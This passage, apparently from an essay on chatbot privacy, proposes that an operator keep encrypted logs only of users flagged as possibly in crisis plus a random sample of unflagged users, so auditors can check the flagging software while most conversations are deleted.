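Retaining logs creates its own risk, because thieves can steal them and courts can demand them. As a compromise, the operator could keep only what an audit would need. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million users, software flags about 7,000 users a week. The operator could store their conversations in encrypted form for a year, along with those of 1,000 randomly chosen users who were not flagged, and delete the rest on its normal schedule. The auditor could then check for both false flags and missed cases, and more than 99.9% of users would have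 nothing in that week's archive. But the archive would include conversations from about 7,000 people whom the software had flagged as possibly in crisis, so the operator would have to guard it more closely than anything else it holds.
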